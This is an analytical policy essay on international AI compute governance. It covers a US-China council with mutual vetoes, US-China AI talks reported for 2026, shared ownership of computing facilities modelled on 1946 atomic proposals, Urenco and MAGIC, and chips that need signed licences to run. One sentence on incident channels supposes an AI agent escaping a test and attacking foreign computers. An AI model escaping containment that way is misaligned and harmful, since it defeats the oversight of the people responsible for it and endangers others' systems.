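Scher and colleagues base their design on the distribution of power. They argue that no agreement is viable without the United States and China, and that the coalition can adapt faster if fewer states have to consent to changes. They also expect both governments to insist on verification based on their own analysis. The CTB must therefore pass everything it receives to both, unfiltered, while each continues its own intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this gives the two powers the assurance they need while limiting their autonomy as little as possible.

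The commentary names the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors as a model for the Council, but the resemblance is weak because no state has a veto on that Board.

### Building up in stages

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures, which require little of governments, and add restrictions as support grows until the full agreement is in place. Arms control has often developed this way. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were hard to detect.

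They suggest that parties could also consolidate chips in order of data centre size. Parties would declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and those above 10,000 in the following 30 days. Smaller clusters would come later, once inspectors and intelligence services had more capacity. However, this would give states with smaller clusters more time to hide them.

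A gradual approach to the whole agreement carries a similar risk. START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time. Ordinary computers could then become dangerous, and no inspectorate could monitor all of them. Either the stages would have to proceed much faster than in nuclear arms control, or restrictions on algorithmic research would have to come early, when governments are least ready for them.

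### When the accused has a veto

Suppose American satellites find an undeclared building in western China with the power supply of a 20,000-chip data centre. The United States asks for a challenge inspection, but the Council can order one only by consensus, so China can block it. If a defector then supplied proof of forbidden training, China could probably block a finding of violation as well. The agreement does not define a "proactive" decision, but declaring a violation and demanding that a state surrender its chips would presumably count as one. The United States could protect an American site in the same way, but a country without a seat, such as Brazil, could not.

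No simple voting rule solves this problem for two members. A majority would require both votes, so the accused state could block any decision against it. If the accused state had to abstain, its accuser would be the only judge. A third member with a casting vote would decide every dispute between the two powers, and they would fight over who that member should be.

Reversing the default would help with inspections, because an inspection would go ahead unless both members agreed to stop it, and the accused could not block it alone. The agreement already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each Party's territory, which would limit harassment. Reversing the default for findings of guilt would be much worse, because any accusation would become a finding of guilt unless the accuser withdrew it.

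The agreement's other defaults offer some protection against the veto. A monitored training run cannot start until both countries' inspectors approve it, and chip-making equipment cannot change hands without both countries' consent. Deadlock therefore stops declared work but not hidden work. The protection also weakens once a run has begun, because only the CTB can then order a pause, and the state whose company is training the model could veto that order.

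The other safeguard is that both states can learn what happened without a formal finding. China could stop the Council from condemning it, but it could not keep CTB data or American inspectors' reports from the United States. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to pursue both verification and enforcement in parallel, so the United States could still respond on its own. China would have to weigh that response before using its veto.

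Vetoing an inspection would also be some evidence of a violation. If Washington had put the chance of hidden training in China at 10%, and expected China always to refuse an inspection if guilty but only 30% of the time if innocent, a refusal would raise its estimate to 27%. If innocent governments refused 80% of the time to protect military secrets, the estimate would rise only to 12%. The agreement tries to make innocent refusals rarer by letting the inspected state approve the team's members and by limiting what they may pass on. The suspicion raised by a refusal would put some pressure on a suspected state, but much less than an inspection it could not refuse.

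### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They met for seven hours and reached no concrete agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024). According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to treat the talks as part of stabilising the whole relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing national security risks.

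The two governments returned to the subject in May 2026, when Trump visited China and agreed with Xi to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At their September summit in Washington, the two leaders added a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled the dialogue for November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

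Trump also told reporters at the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that he was "not looking to open it up". The November agreement would require the United States to do so, since Chinese inspectors would read American training code and could refuse a training run.

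Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November as guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

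Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent counted the understanding on human involvement in major military actions among the trip's main achievements and said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). There are still no public details of the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

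An incident channel lets one government warn another when something has gone wrong, for example when an AI agent escapes a test and attacks foreign computers. The channel does not control compute, because it doesn't limit training, require chips to be registered or open data centres to inspectors. If a company completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP without an incident, its government would have nothing to report.

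Notification can still make stricter measures easier to agree on later. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons. Officials who exchange testing methods may also come to agree on which systems are dangerous. The incident channel and the dialogue resemble the confidence-building measures that Scher and colleagues would start with, but Trump ruled out slowing down when he agreed to the channel and the dialogue.

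American chip policy also runs counter to the November agreement. The most advanced NVIDIA chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, and Beijing objected. The agreement would presume approval for chip sales between Parties, so Washington could still veto individual sales but would have to give up denial as its general policy. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

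### States without a vote

If a French company wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, the CTB would pass what it learned about the run to the United States and China, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run at the company's site. The inspectors would not be allowed to take away data or storage devices, but they would work for the governments of the countries where the company's main competitors are based.

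Other states would also have no protection if the two powers colluded, because the consensus requirement protects each power only from the other. Only Council members can veto an exemption from the training limits, so Washington and Beijing could grant one to a large project of their own that every other state considered dangerous. They could also agree to overlook each other's violations.

The arrangement would also be awkward for China. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation at the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea and said AI should benefit people in all countries. It adds that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. A closed council would fit the American position better than the Chinese one.

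Scher and colleagues reply that the coalition is meant to grow. Any state can become a Party, and the Council can admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. They deliberately name no candidates and leave the seats to negotiation. In the meantime, the Council may invite selected Parties to its deliberations and share sensitive information with them. Unlike outsiders, ordinary Parties could own and make AI chips under supervision.

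Access to the technology may be a weaker incentive than this suggests. KJZZ reported that Trump said in November he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he keeps to that, other states would have less to gain from joining and fewer chips to use in bargaining for a seat.

Joining the coalition is also very different from joining its Council. The article on the Council contains no separate procedure for admitting Council members, so the general rule of consensus would presumably apply. The United States could then block Russia, for example, or China could block Japan. In the early Cold War, the Western and Soviet blocs held up each other's candidates for United Nations membership until a 1955 deal admitted sixteen states at once. Each new Council member would also have a veto, so the Council could not grow much without becoming slower or giving up the consensus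 rule.

### The states that supply the chips

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have more bargaining power than other countries outside the coalition. TSMC makes most AI chips using versions of a single process that probably only two or three plants can run. Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory are just as hard to replace, and Japanese firms supply specialised chemicals and equipment. If one of these states refused to let the coalition monitor its factories, the coalition could not track new chips from the start of production.

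The agreement would require a lot of these states. Inspectors would monitor their factories, and the Council could cap the number of AI chips made each year. The agreement would also restrict research on better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them, though the industry's leading firms depend on such progress. Both Council members would have to consent to transfers of equipment for making AI chips, so China could stop ASML from delivering a machine to Samsung. China has never had such power over Dutch exports. The United States has influenced them by pressing the Dutch government, which in 2019 let ASML's licence to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China lapse.

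These states could therefore demand seats on the Council, or at least a vote on production limits and equipment sales, before they let inspectors in. Their leverage is limited because withholding new chips would not switch off the millions already installed, so it would take years to work and be useless in an emergency. American firms also supply parts that ASML and TSMC need. The coalition would also restrict non-Parties' purchases of all chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which include most of those in phones and computers. A supplier that stayed out alone would suffer badly, but if all four stayed out, the coalition could hardly carry out the threat, because they make many of those chips themselves.

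Taiwan's position is the most difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without becoming a Party, as it does for nuclear safeguards under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. But China, which has no veto at the IAEA, could block any arrangement in the Council that treated Taiwan as separate. Taipei would be equally unlikely to accept inspections as part of China. In Shenzhen, Xi raised the island's status, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. If no arrangement satisfied both Beijing and Taipei, TSMC would count as outside the coalition. Its equipment purchases would then be subject to the presumption of denial, and it could lose access to new lithography machines.

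## International ownership and operation of large computing facilities

Under a universal agency or an American-Chinese coalition, inspectors would watch data centres that companies and governments still owned. Some proposals go further and have an international body own or run the dangerous facilities itself. The fullest case for this is the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, on atomic energy. That January, US Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, with David Lilienthal as chairman. They spent about seven weeks on the report.

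### Why inspection alone looked hopeless in 1946

Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants (1946) first tried to design an inspection system, but in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* they concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security. They reasoned that enrichment plants and reactors operate in much the same way whether their product is used for power or for bombs. If nations owned these plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to work out what each owner intended. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a reason to start a secret programme.

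Inspectors would also fall behind technically. An inspectorate that does no research learns about new methods late, and the operators have a strong incentive to hide them. It would therefore not recognize an unfamiliar kind of bomb factory.

Staffing was another problem. A single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question employees of any rank and track where scientists, probably including students, worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that good engineers would want such a job, and compared the likely recruits to the police squads of the Prohibition era. They also expected so many privileged foreigners in a country's factories to cause constant friction, including accusations of bribery and threats.

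Much of this applies to AI. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and an inspector who has never trained a frontier model might not recognise a new training method. The staffing problem is probably smaller, because meters and repeated calculations could replace many of the staff.

### What the Atomic Development Authority would have owned

Barnard and colleagues proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations take over the dangerous atomic activities from nations. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could operate safer installations under licence, such as small research reactors, with fuel leased from the Authority. They estimated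 that about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly, because the plants that made fuel for the licensed reactors would generate as much power as those reactors did.

If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's mine would have broken the rules, and inspectors would not have had to prove what the uranium was for. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light". Finding an operation that should not exist is much easier than showing that someone is misusing a lawful one. The Authority would still have needed access to search for hidden mines, but its engineers could have done much of the other inspecting while advising the operators of licensed reactors.

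The plan also relied on "denaturing", a treatment that was supposed to make reactor fuel unusable in bombs without extensive processing. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the episode written with AI in mind, notes that denaturing is not technically possible, although people believed it was at the time. Leased computing power has the same weakness, since a chip rented for weather forecasting can also train a language model.

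### Seizure by the host state

Barnard and colleagues accepted that the Authority could not defend its plants against the armies of the states where they stood, and that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They relied instead on spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a state that seized those on its soil would gain no advantage over the others.

Suppose five countries each hosted one nuclear plant of equal size. A government that seized the plant on its territory would control a fifth of the world's capacity, and the other four could take over theirs. The seizure would be clearly hostile, and the other countries would have time to react because the plant would not contain finished bombs. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, thought a state might need 12 months to produce a bomb after a seizure, or much less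 if it had prepared in secret. To lengthen this delay, Barnard and colleagues wanted small stockpiles and plants that were hard to convert to weapons production.

This arrangement would have reduced what a country gained by seizing plants, but it would not have reversed a seizure. If the other countries had responded in kind, the arms race would have resumed, although from a more equal start. The balance would also have taken years to build, and until then most of the plants would have stood in the United States, which would have kept its lead if the plan collapsed. Barnard and colleagues counted this as an advantage, but it gave the Soviet Union a reason to distrust the plan.

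### Baruch, Gromyko and the end of the talks

Baruch, a financier, kept the Authority but added penalties. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for five offences, including the seizure of a plant and deliberate interference with the Authority's work. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto these penalties. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

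Baruch also weakened the principle of ownership. He asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, his version left mining and refining to private industry.

The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first, and five days after Baruch's speech Gromyko (1946) proposed a ban on atomic weapons in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the treaty would have required states to destroy their existing weapons within three months of its entry into force, left each state to punish violators under its own law, and kept the Security Council veto. In July Gromyko said that the Council could impose sanctions and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

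The Soviet position on inspection later softened. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin let his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, though the Soviet Union could have used its veto there to protect itself. At the end of December, ten members of the Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not pass the Council without Soviet consent, and by early 1947 it had failed, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information.

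Neither the Soviet nor the American government wanted an agreement badly enough. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. The order of the steps also made agreement harder, because Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, which would have revealed one of Moscow's few secrets while Washington could still walk away. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

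The veto, which Baruch made the centre of the dispute, probably mattered less. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even with war, whatever the Council decided.

Nobody built the Authority, so its failure in negotiations is little evidence of whether it would have worked. The obstacle was the transition, in which the leading country had to give up its advantage before it could be sure the others would comply, and its main rival had to stop catching up. The United States and China would face the same problem if they handed their best AI facilities to a common body.

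### A single laboratory for advanced AI

The closest AI counterpart to the Atomic Development Authority is the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that only this consortium be allowed to train models above a compute threshold, and they suggest 10^24 FLOP. They think audits of finished models come too late because a system may gain dangerous abilities during training, so they want overseers to be able to monitor a training run and stop it.

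MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading system at the time, and try to make them easier to understand and control. It would build more capable models only if it could prove the earlier ones were safe. Its first products would probably be specialised systems for science and medicine, and it would share their results with all members. Companies could keep developing narrow AI, such as programs that read medical scans.

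The consortium would choose researchers for their expertise, check their security records and conflicts of interest, and try to represent many countries. They would work in separate compartments on computers with no connection to the internet. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and could not work on similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 people at its peak, to show that a large project can keep secrets. However, Soviet spies passed on its bomb designs before the war ended.

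The proposal is vague about who would be in charge. *Taking control* (2023), another statement of the plan, would have world leaders and AI experts decide when further development is safe, but does not explain how they would decide. Hausenloy and colleagues do not name an owner for the buildings and chips, or an official who could order a shutdown. They suggest Singapore as a neutral site, but do not discuss what would happen if the host country seized the facility.

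A single site would also give up the main protection of the 1946 plan, since a government that seized it would have the only facility of its kind. Singapore has little reason to provoke the United States and China by seizing the site, but it could not keep either of them out by force. Hausenloy and colleagues mention an alternative of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. Spreading these among several countries could restore the 1946 plan's protection, but dangerous research might leak from more places.

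MAGIC also differs from the Authority in that it would have a monopoly on large training runs, while other owners could keep their large clusters. Member states would require cloud companies to refuse forbidden runs and would check on one another's enforcement. A private data centre with 100,000 chips would remain lawful as long as it ran existing models, so inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

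To get the "red light" of 1946, states would have to forbid anyone except the international body to possess large clusters. The body could then rent out the clusters' capacity for ordinary work. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a "compute bank" that would supply computing power remotely and monitor its use, but only as an optional addition.

A complete transfer of ownership would require buying roughly 20 million frontier AI chips. If each cost as much as an H100 did in 2025, the chips would cost more than $600 billion, not counting buildings and power supplies. The American atomic plants of 1946 already belonged to the government, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most AI and that it is already in use throughout the economy.

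### CERN and other shared facilities

Politicians and researchers have also called for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN has 25 member states, which fund it and have one vote each on its council. Its site crosses the French-Swiss border, and both countries have agreed with CERN not to enter its premises without permission. International staff run the machines and can switch them off.

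Most proposals for a "CERN for AI" would give researchers more computing power without stopping anyone else from training. In February 2025, the European Commission compared its planned AI "gigafactories" to CERN. Public bodies and companies would jointly finance these facilities, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Such facilities could help to control training only if they operated under a separate limit on it. CERN's convention also excludes military work and requires it to publish its results, whereas a laboratory for dangerous AI would have to keep many of its results secret.

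Jointly owned computers already exist on a smaller scale. LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body that pools European money for supercomputers. CSC, a Finnish public company, operates it for a consortium of eleven countries. LUMI's nearly 12,000 graphics processors are equivalent to about 4,600 H100s, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in about five days at half their peak speed. Finland could physically take over the machine at any time. Its partners accept this because they trust Finland, and a joint American-Chinese facility could not count on such trust.

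A third country could also host a facility under foreign law. Estonia keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg, which has agreed to treat the servers much like an embassy. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments run data centres in the kingdom under their own legal systems. The guest government would own and staff such a site and could shut it down, but the host could also shut it down by cutting the electricity. The guest's only protection against seizure would be the host's promise and whatever pressure the guest could exert on the host.

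### How Urenco separates ownership, technology and the site

Control can be divided among several institutions, as it is at Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to establish the company in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German energy firms, E.ON and RWE, own the remaining third. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and must agree unanimously on major questions such as technology transfers.

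A separate company, Enrichment Technology Company, develops and builds the centrifuges. Urenco owns it jointly with the French firm Orano. Orano's plant in France uses the centrifuges as "black boxes", so its operators can run them without learning how to make them.

Urenco's employees run plants in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, but each host country licenses its plant and can order it to close. International inspectors check the nuclear material. Each of the three founding countries has its own plant, as the 1946 consultants would have wanted.

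| | Title | Staff | Who can switch it off | Protection against seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | the Authority | international | the Authority | similar plants elsewhere, small stockpiles |
| MAGIC | not specified | selected researchers from member states | the consortium, with no official or vote specified | a neutral host and site security |
| LUMI | EuroHPC | a Finnish company | the operator and Finnish authorities | law and trust among partners |
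| Urenco | two governments and two companies | company employees | the company and national regulators | treaties, inspections and plants in several countries |

An AI facility could follow a similar pattern. American and Chinese bodies could jointly own the chips, staff from both countries could run the site, and a third state could provide the land and electricity. If starting a training run required both owners' approval but either could stop it, neither could use the site alone without openly breaking the arrangement. It might be easier to begin with the small cluster that checks declared work by repeating part of it, since companies would not have to give up their own machines for that cluster to be jointly owned.

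Multinational ownership did not prevent the theft of Urenco's centrifuge designs. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. A trained AI model is easier to steal because it is a set of computer files. Owning a share in a plant also does not guarantee receiving any of its output. Iran held an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, another multinational enrichment company, whose plant was in France, but never received enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution.

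### What ownership would change at a data centre

An international operator would have less to hide from inspectors than a private company or a national laboratory. It could design the site to make inspection easy, keep complete records of every job and choose which software runs. If nobody else could lawfully operate such a site, a company could no longer claim that a suspicious job was ordinary commercial work. The operator's own staff could still misuse the machines, so outside inspectors would have to check the site too.

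States can get part of this benefit without buying any chips. Scher and colleagues would forbid large clusters outside monitored facilities, whatever their purpose, so finding a hidden one would be enough to show a violation, as it would under international ownership. Ownership adds most at declared sites, where a national operator would otherwise know more about the facility than its inspectors.

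Other countries would have less time to react to a seizure than in 1946, when Baruch expected a state to need a year to make a bomb. A state that seized 100,000 H100-equivalents in working order could pass the strictest proposed ceiling within hours, though passing the loosest would still take months. If the site already held a powerful model, the state could start copying it at once. Other countries could use similar facilities elsewhere to respond in kind, but they could not get the model back.

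The host might also interfere without sending soldiers. It could delay visas for foreign staff, demand access for its security services or pressure employees who are its own citizens. These would be less clear signals than an armed seizure, and each could have an innocent explanation. Baruch's separate offence of deliberate interference was meant for such cases, though someone would still have to prove that the interference was deliberate. The owners could use chips that stop working without a licence key from abroad, which would make a captured site less useful.

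### Concentrated power

Whoever controlled the only laboratory allowed to build advanced AI could gain enormous economic and military power, and there would be no competing system to check the laboratory's claims or limit its influence. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that a few companies already make decisions about advanced AI in private, and that membership would give other states a say and a share of the benefits. But they would admit only a small group to the most sensitive research. Without voting rules or a right to inspect the laboratory, most members would have to trust what it told them.

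Barnard and colleagues tried to limit the concentration by leaving as much work as possible to individual nations and having a United Nations body oversee the Authority, much as committees of the US Congress oversee federal agencies. This is a better answer because it adds an outside check, but its success would depend on which states controlled the UN body.

A monopoly could also slow safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress, which is one reason they mention the network of laboratories.

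### Facilities outside the system

International ownership of large data centres would not reveal a hidden one. Barnard and colleagues had a good answer to the equivalent problem for atomic weapons. They thought nobody could hide every part of a secret programme, which would need mines, refineries, enrichment plants or reactors, and bomb factories. An Authority that controlled uranium from the mine onward would also notice missing material.

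For chips, this reply works only for future production. An international owner that took delivery of every new chip at the factory could make it very hard to build new secret clusters. But a secret developer could use untraced chips already in circulation, without building a mine or a factory. Hausenloy and colleagues propose registering chips, restricting exports and lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improve. A regime without international ownership could also do all of these things.

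MAGIC's caution could make hidden projects more dangerous. Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research, including research on explosives, so that it would recognise new threats. MAGIC would stop when it could not prove a system safe, while a secret project could continue with riskier methods and overtake it. The consortium could study those methods without training large models, but it would then know less about them than the secret project's developers.

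## Chips that need a licence to run, and who holds the keys

Several researchers have proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Each licence would cover a limited amount of use, after which the chip would stop. Licence keys could help enforce a whole agreement, as well as make a captured data centre less useful.

The main attraction of licensed chips is that they could stop a violator without an army or a vote on sanctions. An ordinary treaty relies on other states to act, and some may prefer to keep trading, whereas with licensed chips they only have to withhold the next licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, add that hardware can restrain actors whom threats do not deter, such as terrorists indifferent to punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. The licence has to expire by itself because the owner controls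 what reaches the chip and could block a command to switch off.

Licences would also make missing chips less alarming. If a government reported that 5,000 chips had vanished in transit, its rivals might suspect a secret data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that proving nobody has issued licences for those chips could restore confidence, even if nobody ever found them.

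### How offline licensing works

Petrie (2024) worked out a simple version, called offline licensing, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. The chip's owner sends the regulator the chip's identification number, and perhaps its location and intended use. If the regulator approves, it issues a small file containing the chip's number, a serial number for the licence, and the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a private key, a number that nobody else has. The chip's software contains a matching public key, which can check such a signature but cannot produce one.

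When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks that the licence is for this chip, has a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used before, and has a valid signature. It then records the serial number, adds the licence's allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it stops and looks for another licence. The chip does not need an internet connection, because its owner can load the licence file by hand.

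Petrie's example is a licence for 10^15 cycles. At about 1.8 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, the licence would last a little over six days of continuous use. The meter measures only how long the chip works, so a regulator could not use it to stop a training run while letting the same chips answer customers' questions.

The design needs only new firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a chip) if the chip already has certain security features, as public documentation suggests the H100 does. Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, and that manufacturers could send the update to existing chips within a year. A version with better physical protection would take two to four years.

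### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and his co-authors also propose a more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. The guarantee processor would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. By adding up the receipts from thousands of chips, the system could certify, without revealing the code or the data, that a model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

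Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of international agreement that could use the device. In the first, the chips only provide evidence, and governments respond to violations by other means. In the second, the chips also enforce common rules, for example by blocking any training run above a threshold. A state could not leave the second kind of agreement quickly, because it could not change the rules alone and would have to make new chips without the device. That would give the others time to react. Either kind could also include licences for particular actions, so a large training run might need signatures from several governments.

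In a simple model of a race between two states, assume that winning is worth about 1.5 times as much to each state as the present balance of power, and that defecting first gives at most a 75% chance of winning. A 10% risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race can then be enough to keep both states in such an agreement. Agreements are therefore more stable when they give the first defector a smaller lead.

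Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that relies on evidence alone is probably better than one enforced in hardware, provided that the evidence is reliable. If one state defected, the other could stop complying at once. If the rules were built into the chips, a state that had secretly prepared to get around them could pull ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Hardware enforcement would be the better choice if a few hours of forbidden computing could give a decisive advantage, but in 2025 they did not find that plausible.

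### The Pause Button's authorities and penalties

Offline licences are one part of the "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. A central authority would set FLOP quotas and issue the licences. It might normally renew them automatically, but could refuse if a chip had moved to a prohibited country, the owner had links to a banned organisation, or new export controls applied. To pause large training runs in general, it would stop renewing the licences they needed.

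An oversight body, either fully international or a group of trusted states, would set the FLOP limits, certify chip designs and authorise firmware updates. A technical body modelled on the IAEA would keep the register of chips, and a council convened by the G7, the OECD or the UN would set export rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the technical body might have no power over sovereign states. In that case, it would report suspicious cases to national regulators and suppliers, who would act on them.

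The penalties fall mainly on companies. A supplier that moved regulated components without declaring them could lose access to them and face export controls and coordinated sanctions. A chipmaker that exceeded its production quota could be fined, blacklisted or stripped of its licence to manufacture. Cloud companies that failed to check their customers could face fines, access bans or prosecution. National agencies would impose many of these penalties, and doing so could take months, whereas a refusal to renew a chip's operating licence takes effect as soon as the old one expires.

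Al Ramiah and colleagues allow the licensing authority to be either a national regulator or a treaty body. A national regulator could stop a reckless company, but it would presumably keep renewing the licences for its own government's secret project. Only an authority that included other states could stop that project.

### Keys for licences and keys for firmware

Petrie leaves open who should decide on licences, but thinks it should probably not be the chipmakers, who might approve a questionable customer to avoid bad publicity. Chipmakers could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved.

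Chipmakers, however, would have the more important power to replace the regulator. In Petrie's design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the chip accepts firmware that its manufacturer has signed. A manufacturer could therefore issue an update containing a different regulator's key. If ten governments shared control of the licences for NVIDIA's chips but NVIDIA alone signed the firmware, the United States could order the company to issue such an update, and the other nine governments would lose their control over the licences.

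Aarne and Petrie would put the firmware under shared control as well. The guarantee processor would hold the public keys of several "approvers", probably major states or groups of states, and would accept an update only if all of them had signed it. Each update would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, and the device would then lock until it received another. If the approvers could not agree on a new update, a majority could extend the old one, so no single state could lock the devices by refusing to sign. Small states could share one approver's key.

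Unanimity protects each approver against rules aimed at its own chips. It also lets the least worried approver decide how strict the rules can become. One government that saw no danger could stop the others from lowering the ceiling as algorithms improved.

### Comparing two of two, three of five and four of five

A chip can require signatures from several key-holders before it accepts a licence. If there are n key-holders and a licence needs k signatures, any k of them can authorise a chip to run. Any n − k + 1 can shut it down by refusing to sign, because too few key-holders are then left to approve a licence. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from a fraction of the key-holders, such as two thirds, mainly so that a thief with one stolen key could not produce licences.

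The table compares three arrangements. The last two columns assume that each key-holder has a 10% chance of failing to sign a legitimate licence and a 10% chance of signing a forbidden one, independently of the others.

| Rule | Refusals that stop a chip | Signatures a key-holder needs from others for its own chips | Legitimate licence fails | Forbidden run gets a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 19% | 1% |
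| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 3 of 4 | 8% | 0.05% |

If the United States and China held the only two keys, neither could license a forbidden project without the other. Because each licence is for a particular chip, either could also switch off the other's chips by refusing to license them. Fear of retaliation would probably make both hesitate, but a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs could still shut down data centres in both countries. China could use a veto in the coalition's Executive Council to protect a Chinese laboratory from condemnation, but its key alone could not keep that laboratory running if the United States refused a licence.

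A three-of-five rule is the hardest to deadlock, because two key-holders can be absent or obstructive without blocking a decision. But it gives a minority the least protection. Three states acting together could license a forbidden project for themselves and switch off the other two states' chips. China would be very unlikely to accept this rule if the United States and two of its allies held three of the keys.

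Requiring signatures from four of the five states that hold keys makes abuse much less likely, since four states would have to collude to allow a forbidden run. But two states could stop everyone else's chips by jointly refusing to sign, and they might demand concessions for their signatures.

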